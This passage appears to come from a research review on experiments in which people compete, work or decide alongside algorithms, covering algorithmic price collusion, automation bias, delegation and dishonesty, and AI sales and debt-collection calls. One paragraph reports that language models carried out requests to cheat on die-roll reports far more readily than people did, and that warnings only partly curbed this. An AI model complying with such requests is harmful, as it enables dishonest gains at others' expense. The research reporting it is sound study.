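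Each match lasted at least 20 rounds, and after every round from the 20th on there was a 70% chance of another. After round 20, a firm can therefore expect about 2.33 more rounds on average (0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + …). The expected loss is 2.33 × 320, or about 747, which is more than the gain of 640. A firm that expects this punishment is better off keeping its price at 100, which makes tacit collusion possible. Undercutting would be profitable if the chance of another round were below two-thirds; at 60%, for example, the expected loss would be only 480.

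Low prices can also persist, because a firm that raises its price alone when everyone else charges 60 earns nothing. Firms that cannot talk to each other have to guess whether their rivals expect high or low prices.

### A forgiving program in three-firm markets

In some markets, Normann and Sternberg replaced one of the three people with a program. It charged 100 in the first round. In each later round, it charged 100 if both rivals had charged 100 in the previous round, 100 or 60 with equal probability if only one had, and 60 if neither had. The program's profits went to a participant who made no decisions, so people who undercut it were still taking money from a person.

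The program punishes undercutting less severely than a person who punishes forever. Suppose one person undercuts, the other then charges 60 permanently, and the program follows its rule. In the next round, the program still charges 100 half of the time, so the undercutter earns 600 on average rather than 480. The expected loss from undercutting falls from about 747 to about 663, barely more than the gain. On this calculation alone, the program should make high prices slightly harder to sustain. Normann and Sternberg nevertheless expected more collusion, because the program always starts with the high price, which removes some of the doubt about what rivals will do.

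The experiment had 309 participants. Some knew exactly whether their market included a program, while others knew only that there was a 50% chance. This table gives the share of all price choices that were high in rounds 6 to 19, including the program's own choices:

| What participants knew | Three people | Two people and a program |
|---|---|---|
| There was a 50% chance of a program | 18.7% | 33.7% |
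| Whether there was a program | 26.2% | 28.2% |

The program raised the share of high prices by a statistically significant 15 percentage points among people who were unsure whether they faced it, but by only 2 points, which was not significant, among people who knew they did. The evidence that an algorithm makes three-firm markets more collusive therefore comes mainly from markets in which people didn't know they faced one. The data are too noisy to establish that knowing about the algorithm caused the difference between the two groups.

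The program's own choices can explain nearly all of the first-round increase in high prices, without any change in what people did. In the first round of a match, people in all-human markets chose the high price about 44% of the time on average. If people in the mixed markets had done the same and the program had always chosen the high price, the overall share would have been (44 + 44 + 100) / 3, or about 63%. That would be a rise of 19 points, and the actual rise was about 18.

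In later rounds, people in mixed markets also chose the high price more often than people in all-human markets. The program probably helped by being more forgiving than people. When one rival had charged the high price and the other the low price, the program chose the high price half of the time, while people did so 26% of the time. People and the program behaved similarly when both rivals had made the same choice. Coordinating on the high price was also simpler in mixed markets, where only two people had to do so rather than three.

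Firms that used the program earned less than their rivals, because any rival that undercut them took all their customers for at least one round. The program raised total market profits, but each firm would have preferred that a competitor adopt it instead.

Participants misjudged which markets had a program. Those who were unsure put the chance of a program at 58% on average if they had played only with people and at 46% if a program had been present, apparently because they associated cooperation with humans.

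In the 2021 version of the study, Normann and Sternberg also tested markets with four firms and found that a program made no significant difference. Larger groups generally find it harder to collude. For instance, if four firms shared the same 24 customers, a firm that undercut a price of 100 would raise its profit from 600 to 1,440. It would gain more in that round than a firm in a smaller market would, and have less to lose later.

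### Programs that learn their own pricing rule

Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, used programs that learned their pricing rules by trial and error, through a method called Q-learning, whereas Normann and Sternberg wrote their program's rule themselves. The market had two or three firms, whole-number prices from 0 to 5, no production costs and 60 customers who would pay up to 4. The competitive price was 1, and the price that maximised the firms' joint profit was 4. After each round, there was a 95% chance of another.

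A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for every combination of prices that the firms could have charged in the previous round, and a column for every price that it could charge next. With two firms, there are 36 rows and six columns. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit, now and in future, that will follow from choosing that price in that situation. Training takes four steps:

1. The program starts with random numbers in the table.
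2. In each round, it finds the row for the previous round's prices and usually picks the price with the highest estimate. Sometimes it picks a price at random in order to learn about it, but it does this less and less often as training continues.
3. It sees its profit and moves the estimate for the chosen price part of the way towards a new figure, which is that profit plus 0.95 times the best estimate in the next row.
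4. It repeats this until the best price in every row has stayed the same for 100,000 rounds.

For example, if the two firms both charge 4, each earns 30 × 4 = 120. The program's estimate for this choice was 1,000, and the best estimate in the next row is 1,200, so the new figure is 120 + 0.95 × 1,200 = 1,260. If the program moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards this figure, the estimate becomes 1,026. Each program learns only from past prices and its own profit, and the process contains no rule about collusion or punishment.

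Werner trained the programs against each other before any person took part. Pairs of programs reached an average price of 3.97, almost the maximum. In 81% of two-firm simulations, the programs learned rules that made undercutting unprofitable. Anyone can read a program's finished rule from its table, which isn't possible with the language models that some researchers now use to run every firm in a simulated market.

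The rule Werner selected for the experiment charges 4 if every firm charged 4 in the previous round, or if every firm charged 1. In almost every other case, it charges 1. It therefore punishes undercutting and returns to the high price once every firm has charged 1 in the same round. The program didn't learn any further during the experiment, so participants faced a fixed rule, much as in Normann and Sternberg's markets.

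The 313 participants knew which firms used a program and that its earnings went to another participant, but not how it worked. These are the average market prices, with the human and mixed markets averaged over three matches:

| Market | Average price |
|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 |
| One person, one program | 2.61 |
| Two programs | 3.97 |
| Three people | 1.86 |
| Two people, one program | 1.32 |
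| One person, two programs | 2.48 |
| Three programs | 2.26 |

In two-firm markets, replacing one person with a program barely changed the price, but replacing both raised it a lot. Studies of German petrol stations, covered later, report a similar pattern. In three-firm markets, replacing one person lowered the price, but the difference is only weakly significant (p = 0.07) because each version had only seven independent groups.

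Prices also depended on participants' experience. In all-human markets with three firms, the average price rose from 1.57 in the first match to 2.40 in the third, when it no longer differed significantly from the price in all-program markets. A single match with inexperienced participants would have made the programs look much better than people at colluding.

People in mixed markets also responded to the program in very different ways, which the averages do not show. Werner estimated that 61% of people who faced one program in the last match kept charging 4 along with it, while another 29% tried to exploit it. They charged 3 when they expected it to charge 4, matched its price of 1 while it punished them, and undercut it again when it returned to 4.

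This exploitation earns more than cooperation in the three-firm market but less in the two-firm one. With two firms, a person facing one program earns 3 × 60 = 180 in one round and 1 × 30 = 30 in the next, an average of 105, compared with 120 from steady cooperation. With three firms, a person facing two programs averages 100 from exploiting them and 80 from cooperating. Yet the estimated share of people who exploited the programs was 29% in both markets, so people apparently did not adjust fully to their incentives.

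### Why the three-firm results differ

Normann and Sternberg found more collusion when one of three firms used a program, whereas Werner found less. The most likely reason is how each program responds after firms charge different prices. If one person undercuts while the other person and the program keep their prices high, Normann and Sternberg's program still chooses the high price half of the time in the next round, so it can restore cooperation even if the two people do not act together. Werner's program charges 1 until all three firms charge 1 in the same round. Both people then have to raise their prices to 4 in the next round, along with the program. If either one doesn't, the program goes back to charging 1. Werner found that most pairs never managed this and settled near the competitive price.

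A person who faces Werner's program alone can restore the high price by charging 1 once and then 4. This may explain why a single program did not lower prices in the two-firm markets.

Normann and Sternberg's firms also had only two prices to choose from, which makes it easier to settle on the same one. Werner's participants always knew that they faced a program, so the closest comparison is with Normann and Sternberg's participants who knew it too. Among them the program made almost no difference, while Werner found a weakly significant fall in price. The two experiments therefore disagree much less than their headline results suggest.

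The result for three firms may also not apply to other Q-learning programs. The 100 best two-firm programs all learned the rule that Werner selected, but only 26 of the 100 best three-firm programs did. Most of the others learned longer or more complicated punishments. When Werner put one person in a market with two programs of the more complicated kind, prices were lower than with the simpler rule, even though charging 4 was the person's most profitable response to them.

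### Programs that recommend prices

A firm may use a program to recommend prices and let a person make the final decision. Hunold and Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion*, tested this in three-firm markets with 162 participants. Sellers could charge any whole-number price from 1 to 10. In each round, all three sellers in a market saw the same recommended price. They knew that the program aimed to raise their joint profits in the long run and that they could ignore it.

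Both versions of the program started by recommending 10. The harsh version responded to any other price by recommending 1 for three rounds and then 10 again. The soft version recommended the lowest price from the previous round until all three sellers charged the same price, and then recommended 10 again. A third of the participants received no advice.

No program set a price in these markets, so any effect came entirely from people's decisions. Each version had six independent groups of nine participants, and the table shows the range of their average market prices:

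| Group average | No advice | Harsh advice | Soft advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2.62 | 1.45 | 1.71 |
| Median | 4.42 | 4.71 | 2.77 |
| Highest | 4.94 | 7.96 | 3.50 |

Soft advice lowered prices, although Hunold and Werner had designed it to raise them. In 86% of the markets with advice, at least one seller ignored the first recommendation. If a seller charged 9, the soft-advice program then recommended 9 to everybody. Three sellers who followed that recommendation would each earn 90, but one who charged 8 instead would earn 240, so sellers had a reason to keep undercutting. Many markets eventually reached a price of 1. Because all sellers were then charging the same price, the program recommended 10, but they ignored it.

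Sellers could not undercut the harsh program's punishment, because 1 was the lowest price allowed. On average, harsh advice left prices unchanged, but it produced some of the markets with the highest prices and some with the lowest. With only six groups per version, the experiment can show that outcomes varied more, but it gives little evidence about which sellers will collude.

Sellers responded to the advice, charging about 0.4 points more on average when the recommended price was one point higher. Part of this link is automatic, because the soft program repeats sellers' own recent prices. When Hunold and Werner controlled for each seller's prices in the previous two rounds, the figure fell to 0.2.

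### Choosing whether to delegate

In these experiments, the researcher decided who had a program, but real firms choose whether to use one. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) gave people that choice, using Werner's two-firm market and Q-learning program. Each of the three versions had 100 participants, who each played five matches. In the baseline, people set all prices themselves. In the outsourcing version, they could hand their pricing to the program for a whole match. In the recommendation version, they could get the program's advice and override it in any round.

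Participants knew that the program aimed to maximise their long-run profit, saw how it had performed in Werner's experiment and played practice rounds against it. Between 45% and 86% used it, depending on the match and version. Take-up was about 29 percentage points higher in the version that let people override the program, and it declined over time in both versions.

In the first match, outsourcing raised the average price from 2.52 to about 3.16. By the fifth match, the average was 3.12 in the baseline, 2.72 with outsourcing and 2.22 with recommendations. People without a program had gradually learned to keep prices high together, but people with access to a program designed to collude had not.

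The average price under outsourcing combines two very different groups of markets. When both firms delegated, the programs charged 4 in every round, with no human decisions after the start. After the first match, this happened in only about a quarter of markets. If a quarter of the markets in the fifth match had a price of 4, the rest must have averaged about 2.3, well below the baseline. The behaviour of people who kept control therefore lowered the average by more than the programs' prices raised it.

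These were the average earnings per round in the outsourcing version:

| | Rival delegated | Rival set own prices |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated | 120 | 57 |
| Set own prices | 95 | 50 |

On average, then, delegating paid more whatever the rival did. But someone who delegated when their rival did not earned far less than the rival, which may have discouraged them from delegating again. In about 35% of such markets, the person competing against the program used the same cycle of undercutting as in Werner's experiment. If the person follows it exactly, the cycle gives them an average of 105 per round and the firm with the program only 15, whereas cooperation would give each 120.

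In the recommendation version, the program's advice failed because people followed only parts of it. They often undercut when it recommended 4 and charged more than 1 when it recommended 1. Since the program recommended 4 again only after both firms had charged 1, charging more made the punishment last longer. Even when both firms chose to receive advice, prices averaged only about 2.5.

Normann and colleagues suggest that people who repeatedly undercut the program cared more about beating their opponent than about their own earnings, since they had enough information and practice to know that cooperation earned more. In a 2023 experiment by Duffy and colleagues, participants knew exactly which strategy their robot opponent would follow, and no other person's earnings were at stake, yet most still defected more often than was good for them. This gives some reason to doubt Normann and colleagues'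 explanation, because some of the undercutting in pricing experiments may be a mistake.

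## Controlled experiments on working with algorithms

Few employees compete with an algorithm, and most instead work alongside one, take its advice or have their bonus decided by it. Researchers have paid people to work under each of these last three arrangements and recorded how hard they worked, whose judgement they used and how honestly they reported their results.

### Effort beside an automated co-worker

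In *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?*, Corgnet, Hernan-Gonzalez and Mateo (2019) built a small assembly line on computer screens. Three workers took turns colouring cells in a seven-by-seven grid to match a pattern. Each had 12 seconds and a colour of their own, so one worker's speed hardly affected the next. A correct cell added 1 cent to the worker's output and a wrong one subtracted 1 cent. In some sessions, a program replaced one worker. It had the same rates of correct, wrong and empty cells as the average person, and participants always knew which position it held.

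Half of the 192 participants were paid for their own output, and the other half earned a third of what their whole line produced. Under this team pay, a correct cell gives each of the three workers a third of a cent. Suppose a worker values a colleague's cent at 0.3 of their own. With two human colleagues, the cell is worth 1/3 + 2 × 0.3 × 1/3, or about 0.53 cents, to that worker. If a program replaces one colleague, no person receives its share, and the cell is worth about 0.43 cents. The worker then has less reason to make an effort, although their own pay hasn't changed.

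People produced 8.3 cents less per five-minute period when the line included a program (p = 0.024). This loss was around 2% of the maximum possible output, which was about 368 cents per period. Participants were already fairly close to that limit, which left little room for a bigger effect.

Corgnet and colleagues argue that the loss is greater under team pay, but their main comparison doesn't show this. The estimated fall was 9.6 cents under team pay (p = 0.057) and 7.5 cents when people earned their own output (p = 0.183). Each estimate has a standard error of 5 cents or more, so the 2-cent difference could easily be due to chance.

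Better evidence for a social explanation comes from workers in the middle of the line, some of whom passed their grid to a person and others to the program. Under team pay, those who passed it to a person produced 35.5 cents more. When workers were paid for their own output, the difference was 5.4 cents and not statistically significant. This fits the idea that people work harder when someone whose pay depends on them can see the result. However, the team-pay estimate uses only 68 observations, and middle workers with a person after them always had the program before them, so the effect of who came after can't be separated from the effect of who came before.

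The program matched average human output, so a difference in the partner's productivity can't explain the drop in effort. Participants also reported similar levels of pleasure and stress with and without the program, which makes a simple dislike of machines a less likely explanation. But the design doesn't show whether participants responded to the program itself or to the fact that nobody benefited from its work. A company's robot earns money for the company, and workers might care about that or be told to. The published version, *Peer effects in an automated world* (2023), calls the co-worker an algorithm instead of a robot, which is more accurate because it only filled in cells on a screen.

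In *Super Mario Meets AI* (2025), Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski tested an AI partner that was better than most people. Two teams of two shared a screen and collected ingredients in a Nintendo game while trying not to bump into one another. After six one-minute rounds, the game's built-in AI replaced one member of some teams, and the teams played six more rounds. Kogut gives the main numbers in Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come on Board* (2024), which puts the sample at 110 teams.

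Playing alone, the AI collected 7.5 ingredients per round and people collected 6.4. If a team's output were the sum of what its members collected alone, replacing a person with the AI would have raised it from 12.8 to 13.9, or about 9%. Instead, teams with an AI collected 8% less than unchanged teams in the first round after the switch. The gap halved over the next four rounds and disappeared in the last. Over the six rounds, the shortfall added up to about three ingredients, or a quarter of what a team collected in a single round.

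According to Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance*, people were worse at anticipating one another's movements after the AI arrived and collided more often. In surveys, 84% preferred their human teammate, and participants reported less trust and motivation. Lack of skill can't explain the loss, and neither can pay, because bonuses went to the whole team and a better partner would have earned everyone more. Teams of low and medium skill collected less with the AI, while the most skilled teams collected slightly more.

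When Harvard Business Review suggested to Kogut that any new partner, human or program, might disrupt a team, he agreed that a departing employee also unsettles routines. But he said the AI was different because its arrival also slowed the neighbouring team, which was still all human. The quick recovery suggests that much of the initial loss came from learning a new partner's habits. A one-round experiment would have found only a loss, while one that ran for weeks might have found a gain.

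### Bonuses and targets set by a rule

A manager can look at the work before deciding on a bonus, but software needs its criteria in advance. In *The impact of process automation on performance*, Strobel (2025) studied this difference in timing with 508 online participants, half of them workers and half managers. Each worker had 120 points and chose how many to give up as "performance". Every point given up earned the manager two. The worker also received a bonus of 120 points, paid by the experimenter, if performance reached a threshold. In the ordinary version, the manager set the threshold after seeing the worker's performance, while in the automated version the manager set it beforehand and a program applied it.

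Workers gave up about 10.7 points less under the automated rule, a large difference given the average of 58. Each worker made a choice for both versions, so the gap can't come from different kinds of people facing each one. The gap was 13.0 points when the manager had chosen whether to automate and 8.5 when a random draw had decided, but these two figures did not differ significantly, so feeling snubbed by the manager is unlikely to be the main reason. Workers rated the two processes as equally fair and trustworthy, but they expected different thresholds.

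Timing might matter because of the payoffs. If a worker expects a fixed threshold of 60, giving up 60 points leaves them with 120 − 60 + 120 = 180 and giving up 80 leaves them with 160, so they gain nothing from the extra 20 points. A manager who sees the 80 points before deciding may feel obliged to pay the bonus, especially as it costs the manager nothing. As Strobel notes, a written company policy would also remove this discretion. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effects of rigid rules than about the effects of machines.

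Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025), in *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, kept the rule the same and varied who imposed it. They paid 244 workers 12 points for each slider they placed at the midpoint of a line. In each round, either a human manager or an algorithm decided whether the worker had to reach a minimum to be paid at all. The minimum was 4, 13 or 26 sliders, depending on the group, and workers placed about 23 in a practice round. The workers didn't know that the algorithm chose at random.

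Dorner and Fellner-Röhling found that a minimum imposed by a person raised output, while the same minimum imposed by the algorithm had no clear effect. Earlier research had led them to expect that workers would resent the minimum and do less. In a trust game afterwards, workers who had been controlled by a manager were less likely to send that manager any money.

Since the minimum had the same financial consequences in both versions, workers must have reacted to its source. Plausibly, a manager's decision, unlike a random draw, is a sign that somebody wants more work. But managers chose when to impose the minimum, so in later rounds they may have picked particular workers, which would explain part of the result with human managers.

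Automated bonuses can also increase effort. In *Trust versus Rewards*, employees were more productive when an algorithm that imitated managers' decisions set the size of the bonus pool than when managers set it, and the firm's profits did not fall. Strobel's managers lost nothing by paying a bonus, which may explain why her results seem to contradict these. Workers have more to gain from a rule that the manager can't override when the manager has a reason to keep the money.

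Dismissals involve a similar trade-off. Strobel describes a 2023 laboratory experiment by Corgnet in which either a person or an algorithm dismissed one of two workers. Workers tended to react worse to dismissal by a person. Those who kept their jobs generally worked harder if a person had made the decision, though in most tasks the difference was not significant.

### When avoiding an algorithm is a mistake

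Algorithm aversion is an error only if the person had good reason to think the algorithm would do at least as well as the human. Without such a reason, choosing the human can be reasonable even if the algorithm would have done better.

Suppose a human forecaster is right 64% of the time, and a manager thinks a new algorithm is equally likely to be right 80% or 50% of the time. The manager should use the algorithm, because its expected accuracy is 65%. It then gets three of its first five forecasts right. Any particular sequence of three correct and two wrong forecasts has a probability of 0.031 if the algorithm is right 50% of the time and 0.020 if it is right 80% of the time. The chance that it is the 80% algorithm therefore falls from 50% to about 40%, and its expected accuracy falls to 62%. The manager should switch to the human forecaster, even if the algorithm really is right 80% of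 the time.

Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 experiments, which used the regression described earlier, are the standard evidence that aversion goes further than this. Participants chose whether the model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. Before choosing, some watched the model forecast, some watched a human, some watched both and some watched neither. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. A lack of information doesn't explain the choice well for people who had seen the model win. It is a better explanation for those who had seen only the model's forecasts, because they had to guess how many mistakes a person would make.

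Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite in their 2019 paper on what they called algorithm appreciation. Their participants made a numerical estimate, received advice and then revised the estimate. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight people give to advice can be measured by how far they move from their first guess toward it. Someone who guesses that a person in a photograph weighs 150 pounds, reads the advice "170" and changes the guess to 160 has moved half the distance, which is a weight of 0.5 on the advice. People gave more weight to the same number when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. Because the number was the same, the difference came from beliefs about its source, not its accuracy. The preference was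 weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced professionals gave the advice less weight than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

Dietvorst's participants watched the algorithm fail and then had to choose one source outright, while Logg's saw no results and could take as much of the advice as they liked. Chugunova and Sele emphasise the difference in how much control people keep. They conclude that people readily use algorithms as support, sometimes too readily, but resist handing over the decision. Consistent with this, people in a 2018 follow-up by Dietvorst and colleagues were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. In the pricing experiment by Normann and colleagues, more people also used the program when they could override it.

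The kind of decision also matters. In a 2018 experiment by Gogoll and Uhl, participants chose whether a person or a machine would carry out a task that determined somebody else's earnings, and most avoided the machine. The researchers tested whether people saw the machine as less useful or trusted it less, but neither explained the result. They concluded that people object to using machines for morally significant tasks as such. If so, showing that the machine is accurate is not enough to call the choice an error, because people may not have been aiming for accuracy.

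In online hiring experiments by Dargnies and colleagues, summarised by Strobel, workers chose whether a human manager or an algorithm would decide between them and a rival. They were more willing to choose the algorithm if they knew that it ignored gender. Managers usually preferred to decide for themselves. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make either group more willing to use it, which is evidence against the idea that people avoid algorithms mainly out of fear of the unknown.

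Self-interest makes workers' choices harder to interpret. A worker who expects to be the weaker candidate does better with an inaccurate judge, so rejecting an accurate algorithm may be sensible. Strobel also describes a 2022 study by Fumagalli and colleagues in which human and algorithmic recruiters had the same information. Workers thought the human recruiters were more biased and gave more weight to personal characteristics, but they had no clear overall preference because some wanted a human and others the algorithm.

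### When a better algorithm leads to worse decisions

People can also rely on an algorithm too much, by accepting wrong answers they could have corrected. Chugunova and Sele distinguish automation bias, the failure to correct an automated system's mistakes, from automation-induced complacency, the failure to monitor the system properly.

A more accurate algorithm can lead to worse decisions if people check its recommendations less. Suppose one algorithm is right on 75 of 100 job applications and another on 85. A recruiter who checks every recommendation corrects 60% of the mistakes and introduces no new ones. With the weaker algorithm, that recruiter is right on 75 + 0.6 × 25 = 90 applications. If the recruiter trusts the stronger algorithm enough to follow it without checking, they are right on only 85.

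Dell'Acqua's recruiter experiment, described earlier, shows this pattern. Recruiters judged applications more accurately with an algorithm that was 75% accurate than with one that was 85% accurate. With the 75% one, they also spent more time on each application and were less likely to follow the recommendation automatically. The more experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference. Dell'Acqua assigned the algorithms at random and gave every group the same task and applications, so neither harder cases nor weaker recruiters can explain the result.

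Checking less may be reasonable for the recruiter, because checking takes effort and finds errors less often when the algorithm is usually right. The employer, however, wants accurate decisions and doesn't have to make that effort. Firms could therefore get better results by rewarding people for finding errors, as well as by buying better software.

*Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* (Brewer Gillham, 2023) reports an experiment that found similar lapses in factory inspection. People checking products found fewer faults if the researchers had told them that a robot had already checked the pieces. This may have little to do with robots, since people in human teams also make less effort when they think a colleague will cover for them.

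In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on reliance on a language model, with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some used GPT-4, and some used GPT-4 after brief training in writing prompts. On 18 tasks that suited the model, all about developing a new shoe, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster and produced answers that graders rated more than 40% higher in quality.

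The researchers designed another task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Consultants had to make a business recommendation from a spreadsheet and interview notes, and the spreadsheet's figures were misleading without a detail in the interviews. Consultants without AI usually solved the case, but those who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. Training in how to write prompts didn't prevent this drop in accuracy.

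These results are for GPT-4 in the spring of 2023. Models have improved so much since then that the experiment no longer shows which tasks they fail at. The loss came from people accepting fluent but wrong answers, which can still happen wherever a current model makes mistakes. These mistakes may be harder to catch now that they are rarer, because people get less practice at spotting them, and Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters suggests that people may also look less carefully. In an interview with Dropbox, Dell'Acqua described the problem as people copying and pasting answers without checking.

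A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but about 0.2 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Perhaps people who know a subject are also better at telling when to overrule the AI's advice.

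In newer experiments, the AI takes a more active part in the work. UNU's *When Your Teammate Is a Bot* describes an MIT experiment in which more than 2,300 people created advertisements with either another person or an AI agent that could chat, edit the work and make images. People paired with an agent produced more per person and wrote better text, while human pairs made better images. Measuring output per person favours the agent, because a human pair's work is divided between two people and a mixed pair's is credited to one. As in the consultants' experiment, the benefit depended on the type of work, and later agents may make better images.

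### Advice, delegation and dishonesty

Economists often measure lying with a private die roll. Participants report the number they rolled and earn more for some numbers than others. Researchers can't prove that any one person lied, but an honest group should report each number about equally often, so they can measure cheating by the excess of profitable numbers. In some newer versions, researchers can see each roll and identify who lied.

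Leib and colleagues used such a game to test advice written by people or by a fine-tuned version of GPT-J. Some participants read advice that encouraged lying, others read advice that encouraged honesty, and a third group read none. Some of those who read advice were told its source. Advice to lie made people less honest, while advice to be honest had no effect. Neither the source nor its disclosure made a difference, which gives little support to the idea that labelling AI advice protects people from it.

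People may also cheat more when they report to a machine. Chugunova and Sele describe an experiment in which participants could earn more by misreporting coin tosses. Participants were significantly more likely to lie when they reported to a computer than to a person, though the task and payoffs were the same. A likely reason is that people care how they look to the person they are lying to. The same concern may explain why, in other studies they review, people disclosed more uncomfortable facts to a computer than to a person, including experiences of violence by a partner.

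Delegating to a machine can also make people more dishonest. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Köbis and colleagues let participants instruct a machine to report die rolls for them. Some wrote an explicit rule for what to report, others chose example data for the machine to learn from, and others set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but fewer than one in five were honest when they delegated by setting a goal. Writing an explicit rule lowered honesty much less.

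All of these instructions could produce the same false reports and the same earnings, so greed alone can't explain why the results differed. The vaguer instructions let people profit from a lie without spelling it out. The effect remained when the researchers made delegation compulsory, so dishonest people choosing to delegate can't be the main cause.

In further experiments, Köbis and colleagues had participants write instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a large language model. Participants did not consistently ask the model to cheat more than they asked a person to, but the models were far more likely than people to carry out requests for outright cheating. Warnings added to a model's instructions reduced its compliance, most effectively when they prohibited the specific form of cheating, but usually did not eliminate it.

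How readily a model obeys is an opponent effect in this report's terms, and it could change with the next model or a differently written safeguard. The tendency to ask for more when the request can stay vague comes from people. It appeared in the study with both simple machines and systems that learn, and changing how obedient the model is wouldn't necessarily remove it.

### Paying to punish people who use AI

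Workers who use a language model may also have to consider how colleagues will react. Surveys find that people regard AI users as lazier and less competent, but respondents give up nothing by saying so. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, measured whether people would pay to act on these opinions.

Researchers first recruited 143 people to count emojis in five pictures, for a bonus of 20p per correct answer. Some worked without AI, while others could press a button to see a language model's answer, which was always correct. The researchers then gave 40p each to 491 other people, chosen to be representative of the UK. These people could keep the money or spend some of it to reduce a counter's bonus, and every penny they spent destroyed 5p. Destroying a full £1 bonus therefore cost them 20p and earned them nothing.

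Each decider made 13 choices, one for a counter without access to the model and one for every possible number of uses from none to five, both where the researchers had recorded the use and where the counter had reported it. The researchers carried out one choice at random. This table shows the average share of the bonus that deciders destroyed:

| Times the counter used the model | Recorded use | Self-reported use |
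|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Deciders destroyed 9.8% of the bonus of counters who had no access to the model. This is the right baseline because some people destroy money for no apparent reason. A counter who used the model for every picture therefore lost about 26p more than one without access. The median decider destroyed only 20% of such a counter's bonus, so a minority of harsh deciders raised the average.

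All the counters in these choices had perfect scores, so deciders couldn't have been punishing poor work or worrying that the model had made mistakes. The remaining explanation is that they thought the money was unearned, and people who rated heavy users as lazier did destroy more. However, the experiment didn't compare AI use with other shortcuts. A counter who had copied from an answer sheet might have lost just as much, in which case the penalty isn't specific to AI. Deciders also saw every level of use one after another, which may have encouraged them to punish in proportion to use.

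Niszczota and Grützner emphasise a "credibility gap": deciders punished people who said they hadn't used the model more heavily than people whose records showed they hadn't. The difference in the table is only 1.8 percentage points. It is statistically significant when a trend is fitted across all levels of use, but people who reported no use did not lose significantly more than people without access.

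The emoji task also leaves the user little to do once the answer appears. An employee who drafts a report with a model still has to choose, check and rewrite, and colleagues may regard that as work. Experience with language models may also reduce the penalty. Deciders who often used the models themselves increased their punishment less as other people's use went up, but the experiment didn't assign experience at random, so it can't show that using the models made people more tolerant.

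## Field experiments inside companies

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers set the task, chose the program and paid people to take part. In a field experiment inside a company, the firm already has the task and the workers, and often the AI too. The researchers vary who works with the AI or who hears about it.

The people in a company field experiment may not know that anyone is studying them, and the outcomes are business records, such as sales, repaid debts or resolved complaints. These records matter to the firm, but they measure what the person and the AI tool produced together. If an AI assistant drafts a reply and an employee sends it unread, output can rise while the employee does less. Researchers studying human behaviour therefore need a way to separate changes in people's effort, attention or choices from work the tool did by itself.

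### Phone calls made by AI

Luo, Tong, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a Chinese financial company to receive a sales call from a voice chatbot or a human worker. The calls offered a loan renewal and followed a tight structure that suited the voice software of the time. When customers didn't know the caller was a chatbot, it sold as well as the company's proficient workers and four times as well as its inexperienced ones.

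Telling some customers at the start of the call that they were talking to a chatbot cut their purchases by about 80%. For example, if 20 in every 100 customers would otherwise have bought, only about 4 would after the disclosure. The software and the offer were the same either way, so the fall is an information effect that comes entirely from customers' behaviour. Customers who were told were curt, had much shorter calls, and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The undisclosed chatbot's match with proficient workers is mainly evidence about the software, because customers who took it for a person had no reason to treat it differently.

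The fall was smaller when the disclosure came late in the call and among customers who had used AI before. It was still far larger than the 18% penalty for players labelled as AI in the laboratory bargaining game. One likely reason is that customers lose nothing by ending an unwanted sales call, whereas the bargainers had to reach a deal to earn anything.

Disclosing the use of AI can also affect employees. *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (2021) reports a field experiment on software that tracks employees' work and recommends improvements. It finds strong evidence of both a "deployment effect", the gain from better feedback, and a "disclosure effect", the loss when employees learn that the feedback comes from AI.

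In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied calls in which a Chinese online lender asked borrowers to pay overdue debts. Each month, the lender randomly selected 10% of newly overdue debts above 300 yuan (about $42). AI callers handled half of these for the first five days, and human callers handled the rest. From the sixth day, human callers handled them all.

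By day 5, the AI callers had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than human callers. They made fewer calls and had shorter conversations, and fewer borrowers promised to pay, so this early gap reflects both the software's weaknesses and borrowers' reactions to it. Once people took over, the gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, then barely changed for eleven months. Borrowers the AI had called first were also 1 to 2 points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments.

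The AI wasn't making these later calls, so the lasting gap suggests that borrowers had changed how they treated the company. A slow start doesn't seem to explain the gap, because collections caught up within days when an inexperienced person made the first call. Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise to a machine feels less binding. Borrowers made fewer promises to the AI and were less likely to keep them.

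The AI callers also changed the human callers' results without necessarily changing their behaviour. After the software improved in the second half of 2021, it collected 3 points more in the first five days, and people collected 3 points less on the sixth day because they were left with harder cases. A manager who looked only at the human callers' records might have concluded that they were slacking.

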